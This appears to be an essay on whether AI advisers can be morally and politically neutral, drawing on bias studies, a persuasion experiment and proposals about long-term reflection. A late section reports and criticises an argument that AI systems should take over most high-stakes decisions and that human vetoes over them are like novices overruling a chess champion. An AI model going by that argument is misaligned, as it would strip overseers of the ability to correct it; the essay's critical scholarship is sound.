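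The comparison with a referee works well for people who disagree about the answer but accept the method. A supporter of the duty view might be glad to see the chatbot present both sides, because she is confident that the case for staying is stronger. Like a referee who enforces the rules without deciding the score, the chatbot presents both sides fairly without deciding which one she will find more convincing.

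Another supporter of the duty view might think that a decent daughter would never consider leaving a helpless parent, and that even a balanced list of reasons for doing so insults him. She would see the even-handed reply as a moral failure. A referee does no wrong to someone who disapproves of football, since she can stay at home. But the chatbot claims to treat this woman's view and the own-life view fairly, and it can do so only by presenting hers in a way she would condemn. The local claim therefore seems true for these two views, at least when an adviser presents both answers as open.

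The comparison with a referee also fails for questions on which almost nobody wants neutrality. If a man asks a chatbot whether to report a neighbour who has taken a domestic worker's passport and makes her work without pay, very few people would want half of the reply to present the neighbour's side. A referee has no reason to care which team wins, because neither deserves to win before the match begins, whereas one side in a moral dispute may already be right.

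An adviser could follow the rule "be neutral only where many people disagree". Today that rule would let it condemn slavery, but in 1858 it would have required neutrality between Lincoln and Douglas. Sandel makes a parallel objection to Rawls, who drew his principles from ideas already present in a democratic society's public culture. In 1858, that culture included a Constitution that accommodated slavery and a recent Supreme Court ruling that Black Americans were not citizens. Deciding which questions deserve a neutral answer therefore requires some moral judgements that do not simply follow current opinion.

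### Should advisers declare a commitment instead?

Joshua-Paul Rebelo argues in AI and Faith's *The Impossibility of Neutral Wisdom* that if neutrality is itself a moral position, an adviser should choose a fuller one and announce it. People who consult a pastor, a rabbi or a secular therapist know roughly what moral outlook to expect, so they can compare the advice with their own convictions. Rebelo thinks mainstream chatbots deny users this information. A chatbot that treats the choice between career and family as personal preference has, he argues, put autonomy above obligation without disclosing it. Users can ask for a Buddhist or a Thomist answer, but most never do, so the default has the most influence. He wants people to be able to compare advisers from many traditions, each open about its commitments.

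Rebelo founded a company that makes a Christian AI assistant, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but his point about defaults is good. His remedy has limits, however. A label such as "Christian" covers many incompatible views, as he acknowledges, and the woman could not learn from it what her adviser thought about care homes. The adviser could also influence her even if she knew its outlook. Comparing several traditions might help her think, but someone who must decide by Friday may consult only one.

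His demand for honesty does not require giving up neutrality, either. A chatbot could tell the woman that it presents both answers because its makers think the decision should be hers, and that some religious and moral traditions would disagree. It would then have declared its commitment and could still be neutral between the duty view and the own-life view.

Neutrality can be a contestable ideal and still be the best one available to people who disagree. Suppose 100 people must share one adviser. Forty hold the duty view, 35 hold the own-life view and 25 hold the welfare view. Each group would prefer an adviser committed to its own view, then a neutral one, then one committed to a rival view. Even if nobody thought neutrality was the highest value, the neutral adviser would win every two-way vote, beating the duty adviser by 60 to 40, the own-life adviser by 65 to 35 and the welfare adviser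 by 75 to 25.

The result depends on what people rank second. If the 25 supporters of the welfare view preferred the duty adviser to the neutral one, perhaps because they thought families did better with firm guidance, their votes would switch to the duty adviser, which would win 65 to 35. The votes also show only what people would settle for, and many voters liked Douglas's neutrality about slavery because they could settle for it.

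The example assumes that everyone has to use the same adviser, which is often false. The woman could consult one that shares her convictions, and her brother could consult another. But if they decide together what to do about their father, neither is likely to accept the other's adviser. They could both use a neutral adviser for that conversation, even if each would choose a different one alone.

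## How close to neutrality do today's AI systems come?

Even if no adviser can be perfectly neutral, one may come closer than another. Fisher and colleagues think political neutrality in AI is impossible, but they take from Raz the idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways to approximate it.

### Impossible between which views?

Two of their reasons came up earlier: that the political centre is itself a position, and that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance. They add that doing nothing favours the stronger side, and that nobody can confirm an adviser is neutral, since its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. They also give technical reasons. People choose a model's training texts and rate its answers during training, and both can introduce unintended bias. A model's answers also vary by chance, so a model that was neutral on average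 could still lean one way in a single reply.

These reasons don't establish the local claim. An adviser can be neutral even if its neutrality is hard to confirm, just as a coin can be fair even though no number of tosses would prove it. Biased training data makes it likely that a model favours one side on many questions, but not on all of them, and its makers can test it on a named pair such as the duty view and the own-life view. Chance variation between replies can influence a decision without being partial, like the coin toss that decides which option comes first. Whether silence favours the stronger side depends on the baseline, as in Raz's example of Uruguay.

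Fisher and colleagues nearly accept this, granting that neutrality of justification may be possible for anyone who accepts that it rests on specific values. Their argument therefore supports the general claim and the stance claim, but an adviser could still base its actions only on reasons that favour neither of two named views.

### Eight approximations

Four of their techniques apply to a single answer, three to everything one system says, and one to all AI systems together. The table shows how the techniques apply to the woman with the job offer.

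| Technique | What the chatbot would do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to answer | She gets no help |
| Avoidance | Explain how care homes work without answering | The reply may frustrate her, or a plain fact may sound like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | Present every reasonable view | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and the reply gets long |
| Output transparency | Take a side and label the answer as one-sided | The answer can still sway her |
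| Uniform neutrality | Answer the same way whoever asks | The answer ignores her circumstances |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirror her own leaning | It may strengthen that leaning |
| System transparency | Publish the system's known leanings | Knowing about them may not protect her |
| Neutrality through diversity | Be one of many advisers with different leanings | She has to find and compare them |

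Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, and none does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, falling short only on user agency. But a system that treats every user alike can still give them all the same slanted answer.

The techniques also don't all approximate the same thing. If one daughter is inclined to stay and another to leave, they get the same reply under uniform neutrality and opposite replies under reflective neutrality. Both kinds of transparency reveal a lean without reducing it. Raz's remark about degrees makes most sense for a single standard, such as helping two sides equally, where a 55 to 45 split is closer to neutrality than 80 to 20. It is harder to say whether a refusal is closer to neutrality than a labelled opinion.

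Fisher and colleagues put several kinds of question to models available in early 2025 to see which techniques the models already used. They first decided what response each kind should get. For disputed political opinions, they wanted several reasonable views, and GPT-4o gave these 99.3% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers and Meta's Llama 3.3 in about 8%. For questions based on the United Nations' declaration of human rights, they wanted a direct answer. GPT-4o gave one 65% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 69% of its answers and avoided the question in another 17%.

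Marking Claude down for this assumes that human rights are settled. Most people would probably agree, but that is a moral judgement, and the scoring depends on it from the start. GPT-4o also sorted the answers, including its own, into categories, and a human check of a small sample found only 75% agreement. A later summary, Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), reports that of ten models, the open-source ones showed more political bias overall.

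### Asking both sides to judge the answer

People who disagree about an issue could judge what a neutral answer looks like, instead of leaving that to researchers. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposed that an answer to a controversial question should win as much approval as possible from each side, and equal approval from both.

Stray considers and rejects a more obvious test, whether the answer changes anyone's mind. He cites an experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues in which conversations with language models moved people towards voting for Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. A company could train a model to have no such effect by rewarding it whenever voters' intentions stayed the same. But the model might then learn to hide good arguments, or even lie, because good arguments change people's minds. This is a strong objection to training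 for neutrality of effect, if that means leaving people's existing views unchanged.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, by Stray and colleagues, makes the proposal precise. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the two sides' average approval of an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method first discards any answer if another gets more approval from one side and at least as much from the other side. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier. The most neutral of these is the one with the smallest gap between *s*₁ and *s*₂. The paper calls this "maximum equal approval".

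Suppose the chatbot has three possible replies to the woman, and people who hold each view rate them.

| Reply | Duty view | Own-life view | Gap | Does another reply beat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | No |
| B | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 | No |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 | Yes, B |

Reply C has the smallest gap, but only because both sides dislike it equally. Both sides like Reply B more, and this rules out C. Of the remaining two, B has the smaller gap, so it is the most neutral. Without the first step, a reply that annoyed everyone equally would count as the most neutral.

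### What 7,434 people approved of

Stray and colleagues tested this definition on 20 disputed issues in US politics, such as abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue they adapted ten questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and others angry. Five models gave their default answers to each question, with minimal instructions. GPT-5.4 also wrote three answers to each question, one for each side and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about reasonable disagreement. This made eight answers to each of the 200 questions, or 1,600 in total.

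Each of 7,434 Americans read four answers, each on a different issue, without knowing which model had written them. They responded to seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response", producing 208,152 ratings. The table shows the average approval from the more conservative and more liberal side of each issue, and how often each answer was the most neutral of the eight.

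| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Most neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% of issues |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
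| GPT-5.4, for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

By default, GPT-5.4 pleased liberals more than conservatives by 12 points on a 100-point scale. When it wrote a paragraph for each side, the gap was 1 point. The default answers therefore show how companies have set up their models rather than how even-handed the models can be. Each side also approved of the balanced answer almost as much as an answer written for that side.

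Grok's default answers had an equally small gap, but they resemble reply C, because other answers usually pleased both sides more. The average also obscures opposite leans on individual issues. Grok's answers pleased liberals more on abortion and affirmative action, and conservatives more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. A model that favoured one side on half the issues and the other side on the rest could look neutral on average without giving any neutral answers.

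The scores show positions on a five-point scale, not percentages of people. A score of 0.5 is the middle of the scale and 0.75 means "agree", so 0.68 is mild approval. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, which is encouraging, though far from enthusiastic approval.

Some participants objected to balance itself. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower for a balanced answer on abortion than for one that took their side. Liberals' approval was 14% lower for a balanced answer on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of a balanced answer on school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". The supporter of the duty view who thinks that even a balanced list insults her father would probably respond similarly. This experiment gives the local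 claim some support for people like her, but most participants did not react so strongly. Only 4% of balanced answers got very low ratings, compared with 7% of default ones.

### The values inside the measure

Researchers need a list of sides before they can measure maximum equal approval. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing the sides by how many people hold each position. If researchers look for four sides among 1,000 people, any like-minded group of at least 250 is guaranteed representation. This avoids the counting problem for balanced answers, since dividing the duty view into ten variants would not add supporters. But a view held by 100 people could be left out, however good its arguments. The method also depends on who can take the survey. Researchers could easily ask 1,000 daughters about the care home, but many of the fathers would be too ill to answer. Similarly, an 1858 survey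 of American voters about slavery would have left out enslaved people.

Someone also has to choose which question defines each issue. The study sorted people by their answers to one question per issue, and for abortion it asked whether it should be legal. Asking whether abortion is wrong would have produced different groups, because a person can think it is wrong and still want it to be legal. All 20 questions were about policy, so the study shows what people want from an answer about laws. They may want something else from advice about their own lives.

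Equality between groups is another value. Suppose 900 people hold one view and 100 hold another, and the chatbot has two possible answers. The larger group rates the first answer at 0.75 and the smaller group rates it at 0.60. Both groups rate the second at 0.61. Neither answer is rated higher by both groups, so the second scores better on the measure because the groups rate it equally. Choosing it over the first lowers average approval across all 1,000 people from 0.735 to 0.61 and raises the smaller group's approval by only 0.01. Someone who judged answers by total satisfaction would prefer the first.

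Stray and colleagues favor equality, though they allow that other weights may sometimes be better. Their reasons are that equality protects minorities and may keep people on both sides using the same source of information. These are good reasons, but they come from a view about how people who disagree should live together.

Finally, people can approve of an answer that is false. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they leave this for later research to test. Such objections could help only if at least one side noticed the error. If both groups of daughters overestimated how quickly residents settle into care homes, a reply that repeated their mistake might score higher than one that corrected it.

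Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues developed a rival measure, the OvertonScore, in a 2026 study with 1,208 participants. It relies less on approval. As Stray and colleagues describe it, the score is the share of views within the "Overton window" (the range a society treats as acceptable) that an answer includes. An answer that covers four out of five such views would score 0.8. Adding a view never lowers the score, even if the answer becomes tiring to read or one group likes it less. Maximum equal approval takes those drawbacks into account. Both measures need a rule for which views to count.

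### What companies and the US government mean by neutral

Companies mostly test their own models without asking the public. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

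OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics and had one of its own models, GPT-5, score the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. The worst-case scores for two older models were 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. All the models did worst on emotionally charged questions, especially strongly liberal ones.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is a poor measure of bias in political conversations, because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, nearly 10% of the political ones could be biased and the estimate would still hold.

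Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models for "even-handedness" by giving each one pairs of requests on the same topic from opposite political sides, such as for essays defending each party's health policy, and checking whether the two responses show similar depth, effort and evidence. Across 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, and its grades agreed with GPT-5's 92% of the time, but two models can agree because they share a bias. Claude, Grok and Llama were also tested with their companies' standing instructions, which Anthropic says can make a considerable difference, while GPT-5 and Gemini were not.

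Stray and colleagues criticise the tests used by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as proprietary and opaque, and say that all three consider only the divide between American liberals and conservatives. The first criticism is partly unfair to Anthropic, which published its questions and grading instructions. The second is stronger, since in Stray and colleagues' own study, participants' views on the death penalty and labour unions hardly followed that divide.

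Different tests can also give different results for the same model. Maverick scored far below the other models on Anthropic's test, but in the approval study its default answers were about as lopsided as GPT-5.4's. Both results could be right, because one test often asked models to argue for a side and the other asked them to answer questions. But a buyer who wanted "the most neutral model" would choose differently depending on the test. Even on the same test, graders can score responses differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes accepted a pair of responses as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

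The US government uses a different definition. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covering language models that federal agencies buy. The head of the White House budget office later issued guidance on applying it, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Under this guidance, models must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

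The word "intentionally" makes this largely a rule about neutrality of aim. A model that picked up a lean by accident would not break it, although the order also says that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The exception for judgements that users can readily see seems to allow an adviser that openly declares its commitments. Vought gave agencies until March 2026 to update their buying rules. Agencies must ask sellers for documents about each model and a way for users to report violations. They may also ask for bias test results, but the guidance sets no minimum score. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) repeated the two principles to its own buyers in May 2026.

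The White House order takes a side on what counts as ideology. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), it names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the biases to exclude. Whether excluding these ideas makes a system more neutral depends on the baseline. Supporters of the order could say that it only removes a lean that companies had added, but people who consider them part of ordinary fairness would say that it adds one.

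| Source | What "neutral" means | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Avoiding five faults in political answers | OpenAI's own model |
| Anthropic | Equal depth and effort for opposing requests | Anthropic's own model, checked against others |
| US government | No intentional, hidden partisan or ideological judgement | Agencies, from sellers' documents and users' reports |
| Stray and colleagues | The highest approval that both sides share equally | People on each side |

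OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests are closest to what Patten calls neutrality of treatment, since they compare the responses a model gives each side. None of the four standards measures whether people change their minds, so none tests neutrality of effect.

### Do these standards cover moral advice?

OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government address neutrality mainly in politics. OpenAI comes closest to everyday moral questions. Its topics include gender roles and parenting, and one of its questions is "Are young moms happy?" Anthropic wants Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", but this guidance appears in a list of rules for political topics. The US order covers only models that agencies buy, and it is unclear whether a belief about what daughters owe their fathers would count as ideological.

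The woman's question has no obvious liberal or conservative side. A chatbot could score perfectly on all of these tests and still nudge every daughter who asked towards the care home. Requests for personal guidance made up about 6% of the Claude conversations in the sample described at the start, so companies' reports leave a large gap.

OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, go somewhat further than its test. The company says its models should avoid "steering users with an agenda", a standard close to neutrality of aim. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral* reported that an earlier update extended this approach to topics that some people consider morally wrong or offensive. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* gave the example of a user asking for help starting a tobacco company, where the chatbot would raise no ethical questions unless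 asked.

This leaves the moral decision to the user but omits the health of future smokers, which on many moral views is the main reason not to start the company. A user who had already dismissed that reason would notice no difference, but one who had not thought of it might have wanted to hear it.

The companies' reasons for restraint are themselves moral. Anthropic says that a model which unfairly favours some views fails to respect the user's independence. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives "human autonomy and intellectual freedom" as the reason its models should follow instructions rather than pursue their own idea of what benefits humanity. The stance claim would lead us to expect such moral reasons, and someone who ranks obligation above autonomy could object to them.

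Both companies also let others change how their models behave. Some of the rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) are defaults that users or developers can override, and businesses that build products on Claude need not follow Anthropic's standards for political topics. The woman may therefore get an even-handed reply from a company's own chatbot and a one-sided reply from an app that uses the same model.

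### A view from everywhere?

A language model might be impartial without special effort because it has learned from so many people. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that such a model might have a "view from everywhere". He contrasts this with Rawls's best-known thought experiment, which seeks impartiality by having people choose principles for their society without knowing their own class, race, sex, talents or beliefs. A model might instead reach impartiality by combining many identities, since it was trained on the arguments of both rich and poor people but is neither rich nor poor itself.

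Neuman presents this as a hypothesis and lists four explanations for answers that sound impartial. The model may really reason without regard to identity. It may average the opinions in its training texts. It may repeat the outlook of the educated, English-speaking institutions that produce much of that text. Or companies may have rewarded it for using words such as "fairness" and "inclusion" in the last stage of training. The answers could look much the same in all four cases.

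Evidence from a year earlier counts against simple averaging. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate 116 short descriptions of bad or odd behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one, a girl ignores her father's orders and takes the car after her curfew. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis compared the models' ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans, published in 2015.

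On average, the models judged cruelty, unfairness and violations of liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and disloyalty, disobedience and violations of sanctity more leniently. In earlier research, American liberals put more weight on care and fairness than on loyalty, authority and sanctity, while conservatives weighed all five about equally. Almost every company's larger, more capable models were further from the human average than its smaller ones.

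If models were averaging everyone's moral opinions, one might expect the better ones to move closer to people. The comparison is a limited test of this because the human ratings came from Americans and were a decade old. Kirgis also warns that his samples of questions and answers were small, and that he cannot tell which stage of training caused the differences. For instance, the models may be lenient about disloyalty because they were trained to be honest, since loyalty often requires people to keep quiet. Most of the models in the approval study are newer than these 21, but four out of five defaults in that study still pleased liberals more.

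These ratings don't show which side a model would favour in the care home case. Giving more weight to suffering might favour staying with a frightened father, while giving less weight to loyalty and authority might favour leaving him. The human average isn't a neutral point either. Suppose 60 of 100 people rate an act at 4 and the other 40 rate it at 0. A model that gave the average, 2.4, would agree with neither group. Neuman similarly warns that one moderate answer can hide several incompatible ones.

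A model could be perfectly impartial between people without being neutral between moral views. Neuman refers to the economist John Harsanyi, who used a thought experiment like Rawls's and reached a different conclusion. In a society of ten people, for example, one policy might give nine people a well-being of 10 and the tenth 1, while another gives all ten 8. Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and wants the highest expected well-being, so they pick the first policy, which gives (9 × 10 + 1) / 10 = 9.1 rather than 8. Rawls gave priority to the worst-off person, so he would favour the second, under which that person has 8 rather than 1. The two methods lead to different conclusions about what is just, although neither takes account of who anyone is.

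Neuman proposes experiments that could separate his four explanations. Researchers could describe invented groups, such as the Orins, Belans and Taves, and give each a level of income, health and opportunity. If a model changed its decision when familiar names replaced the invented ones, it would be responding to the names rather than to who was worse off. Researchers could also compare a model before and after its developer trained it to give preferred answers.

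If such tests revealed a lean, a company could add texts from groups whose writing is scarce. It would then have to decide how much weight to give each group, and Neuman says there is no neutral way to do this. In the care-home case, people with advanced dementia write very little, so a model's training texts will include far more by daughters about such fathers than by the fathers themselves.

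## What changes when a whole society reflects with the same adviser?

If a chatbot nudges the woman with the job offer towards the care home, one family bears the consequences, and she can bring her father home if the move goes badly. Some philosophers expect AI advisers to help with decisions that are much larger and harder to reverse.

Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that humanity go through a "long reflection", in which people work out what they value before they do anything permanent. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord places this period after humanity has made itself safe from extinction and other lasting catastrophes. The choices that follow might include how to use the resources of other planets and stars, and whether to create huge numbers of conscious machines.

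The proposed length of the long reflection has fallen since MacAskill first described it. Torges (2026) recounts in *How long is the long reflection?* that in 2018 MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, or perhaps a million. By 2026, supporters of a similar idea, "viatopia" (a state from which society can steer itself towards a good future), were suggesting that the reflection might not take long. Torges has the impression that people in the field take a period of weeks or months seriously.

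Some people expect AI to do much of the thinking. Torges agrees that AI can speed up what he calls "learning", such as finding new evidence and arguments. He doubts it can speed up "becoming", or changing what one values, which he thinks happens at a human pace. An adviser might explain the arguments about animal suffering in an afternoon, but someone who found them convincing could still need years to care about animals differently.

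AI advisers may become part of how a society reflects even if nobody plans it. In an interview recorded in February 2026, MacAskill told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he expects AI systems to advise heads of state and guide individuals through ethical dilemmas. He thinks people will hand these systems more and more decisions, and that many will be happy to be guided because they have no strong views.

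An unnoticed tilt would matter more for a whole society than in the care-home case. The woman may have friends who consulted someone else and tell her that her reasoning sounds odd. If everyone had reflected with the same adviser, nobody's views could reveal the tilt. The resulting decision might also be permanent.

### Leans that cancel and leans that do not

Suppose a society votes on whether to allow the creation of conscious machines, and 48% would vote yes without any advice. An adviser's lean is the number of percentage points it adds to the yes vote among its users, with a negative lean reducing that vote. There are 1,000 advisers, each with the same number of users. Their leans are independent and average zero in the long run, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 5 points.

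The average lean of the 1,000 advisers has a standard deviation of 5 / √1,000, or about 0.16 points. Reversing the result would take an average lean of more than 2 points, which is over 12 standard deviations and practically impossible. If all 1,000 advisers share the same 5-point lean towards yes, their leans don't cancel out and the yes vote rises to 53%.

Real advisers probably fall somewhere in between. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two advisers' leans, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. With *n* advisers, the standard deviation of the average is

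5 × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*).

| Correlation between leans | 10 advisers | 1,000 advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 points | 0.16 points |
| 0.1 | 2.18 points | 1.59 points |
| 0.5 | 3.71 points | 3.54 points |
| 1 | 5.00 points | 5.00 points |

If the advisers' leans have a correlation of even 0.1, 1,000 advisers are no better than ten independent ones. Unequal use has a similar effect. If one adviser has 60% of the users and the other 999 share the rest, the figure is 3.0 points even when all the leans are independent.

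Models that learned from similar texts, through similar training, may well share leans. Many apps also run on the same few models, so 1,000 advisers could in effect be only a handful. Earlier evidence also suggests that models share leans. Kirgis found that models from several companies tended to differ from Americans in the same direction, and all four of Van Nuenen's models leaned less towards ending relationships than the Reddit commenters did. Neither study estimated the correlation between advisers' leans, so nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth.

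Independence protects only the collective result, since each user still gets advice that typically leans by about 5 points.

### How far can a chatbot move moral views?

A shared lean is dangerous only if advice changes what people think. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports an April 2026 experiment in which Yue Teng and colleagues asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). One act was a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly.

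After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four acts, the chatbot tried to change the rating, arguing for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. For the other four, a control chatbot discussed something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each act again right after the conversation, and 47 of them gave a third rating about two weeks later.

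| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Towards leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The steering chatbot worked largely by choosing which considerations to raise. To make people stricter, it asked about foreseeable harm, the duties of a role, and alternatives they had overlooked. To make them more lenient, it asked about motives, pressure, and whether the harm could be undone. This supports the claim that an adviser can influence moral judgement by selecting considerations, even if it never states an opinion.

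The changes in the control condition were not statistically significant, which shows only that people's ratings stay fairly steady when they talk about something else. Nobody had a balanced moral conversation, so the experiment did not test whether one would leave ratings unchanged. Testing that would require a third chatbot that discussed the same acts and raised considerations on both sides. If ratings still moved, the chatbot might have been biased, or participants might have thought of something new.

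The experiment gives a modest reason for optimism about neutral conversation. The same model moved people in either direction depending on its instructions, so discussing morality with an AI does not inevitably push people in one particular direction. An instruction somewhere between the two might have no average effect.

How long the effect lasted is less clear. The chatbot always pushed ratings away from the nearer end of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people repeat them. To check for this, Teng and colleagues looked separately at control ratings that had started high or low. These had not moved significantly straight after the conversations, so drift does not explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, the high control ratings fell, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers conclude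 that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between these two sets of ratings narrowed, which casts doubt, at least for leniency, on their claim that the effect grew stronger.

Chatbots can change other beliefs too. Teng and colleagues cite a study by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which personalised conversations with GPT-4 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and one by Salvi and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4, when given personal information about the people it was talking to, was more persuasive than human debaters on political issues. Like the Hong Kong experiment, these studies tested chatbots that were trying to persuade, so they are better evidence of what an adviser could do if its makers wanted to steer people than of how much an ordinary adviser does.

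### Raising what the user has missed

An adviser could try to improve people's reflection without claiming to be neutral. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a tentative note from the research organisation where MacAskill works, drafts rules for such an adviser. Under these rules, the adviser should ask whether the user has framed the decision well, suggest options they have overlooked, and point out when a choice deserves more time or should involve more people. If the user has missed an important ethical consideration, the adviser should raise it openly without pretending that it settles the question.

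In one example, a senator's aide asks which health bills to prioritise. The senator wants bills that can pass and will be popular in her state. The ideal reply recommends bills by those criteria. It then separately mentions, as something the aide is free to ignore, a pandemic-preparedness bill that does poorly on both criteria but "could matter enormously" in another pandemic.

This seems fair to one aide, but if the aides of all 100 senators consulted the same adviser, every office would hear about the same bill. The adviser's openness about what it was doing would help each aide resist the lean, but the replies would still all push in one direction instead of cancelling out. People who think the bill is valuable would welcome this, while a senator who thinks health agencies already have too much power might see it as a lobbying campaign.

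The draft also gives the adviser a test for when to challenge a user's framing: "would the user thank you for this reframe, either now or in hindsight?" This is a sensible guard against preaching, but hindsight is a weak check on an adviser that changes people's values, because those people may thank it for the change.

MacAskill defends a similar middle path between an AI that is as obedient as a hammer and one with goals entirely its own. He wants advisers to have some "prosocial drives", such as helping users to reflect on their values and consider other people, but not to promote a particular moral view. He thinks any vision of a good outcome that they work towards should be broad or uncontroversial.

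Wiblin objected that it gives many people "the creeps" to imagine an AI weighing their requests against its own plan to make them better people. They might accept this from a system with values they shared, but if people with a very different philosophy had programmed it, they would wonder how it was altering its answers to push them around. MacAskill replied that current systems already refuse some unethical requests, and that a nudge can be better for users by their own standards.

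His reply works best for advice that users would endorse once they understood it, and less well for the long reflection, which is partly meant to question what everyone accepts. An adviser that relied on uncontroversial values would support today's consensus just when people were supposed to be examining it. MacAskill also worries about who sets these drives. He points out that a handful of companies currently decide how AI systems use their discretion, and Wiblin adds that only a handful of people inside those companies may be deciding.

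### Handing over the decisions

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes much further, arguing that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could become more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. Nearly every past society committed serious moral wrongs, and ours is probably no exception. He thinks advice alone would not be enough because people would ignore it. If a superintelligent adviser announced that wild animal suffering was a moral emergency, most people would carry on as before.

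He sets conditions for the handover. Developers would need strong evidence that the systems were not hiding other motives. The systems would also have to be good at philosophy, have consistent preferences, be willing to revise their values, and have a record of good decisions when less was at stake.

This proposal replaces neutrality with moral accuracy. If there are moral truths, AI systems should find and follow them. If there are none, they should act on a compromise between the views people would hold after ideal reflection. In the proposal's example, 50% of people would end up believing that more total well-being is always better, 30% would accept a second theory, and 20% a third. The systems would decide as though the three groups had seats in a parliament in those proportions. But the proportions could depend on how people reflected, so an adviser that leaned towards one theory could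 give that theory extra seats.

Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over such systems to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. The comparison only works if people can tell who is better, as they can from Carlsen's results. People who disagree about ethics also disagree about what counts as better moral judgement. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that ethics is hard to verify, and suggests asking professional philosophers whether the systems surpass the best humans. That would use the judgement of today's philosophers to test a system meant to correct today's moral mistakes.

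*AI strategy given the need for good reflection* favours a more gradual approach, in which AI is first used to make many people wiser and better at cooperating, and they might then choose to hand over control. Good reflection would then be in place before the handover and would not depend on it going well.

People might also be tempted to skip the reflection by asking an AI to predict its result. A footnote in *ForeWord*, the Forethought newsletter that published Torges's essay, describes someone who might become cynical if an AI predicted cynicism, and generous if it predicted generosity. Either prediction would come true, so by choosing which to reveal, the AI would be making the person's choice. Similarly, if a trusted adviser announced what humanity would conclude after 10,000 years of debate, people might adopt that conclusion and never hold the debate.

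### Disclosure, variety and reversibility

The proposals rely on three main safeguards where they give up neutrality. One is disclosure, which Forethought's draft uses to give users a chance to discount what they hear. Relying on disclosure assumes that people ought to know what is influencing them and decide for themselves, which someone who cared only about good outcomes might not accept. Knowing about a bias may also offer little protection. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even when the researchers had warned them about the bias.

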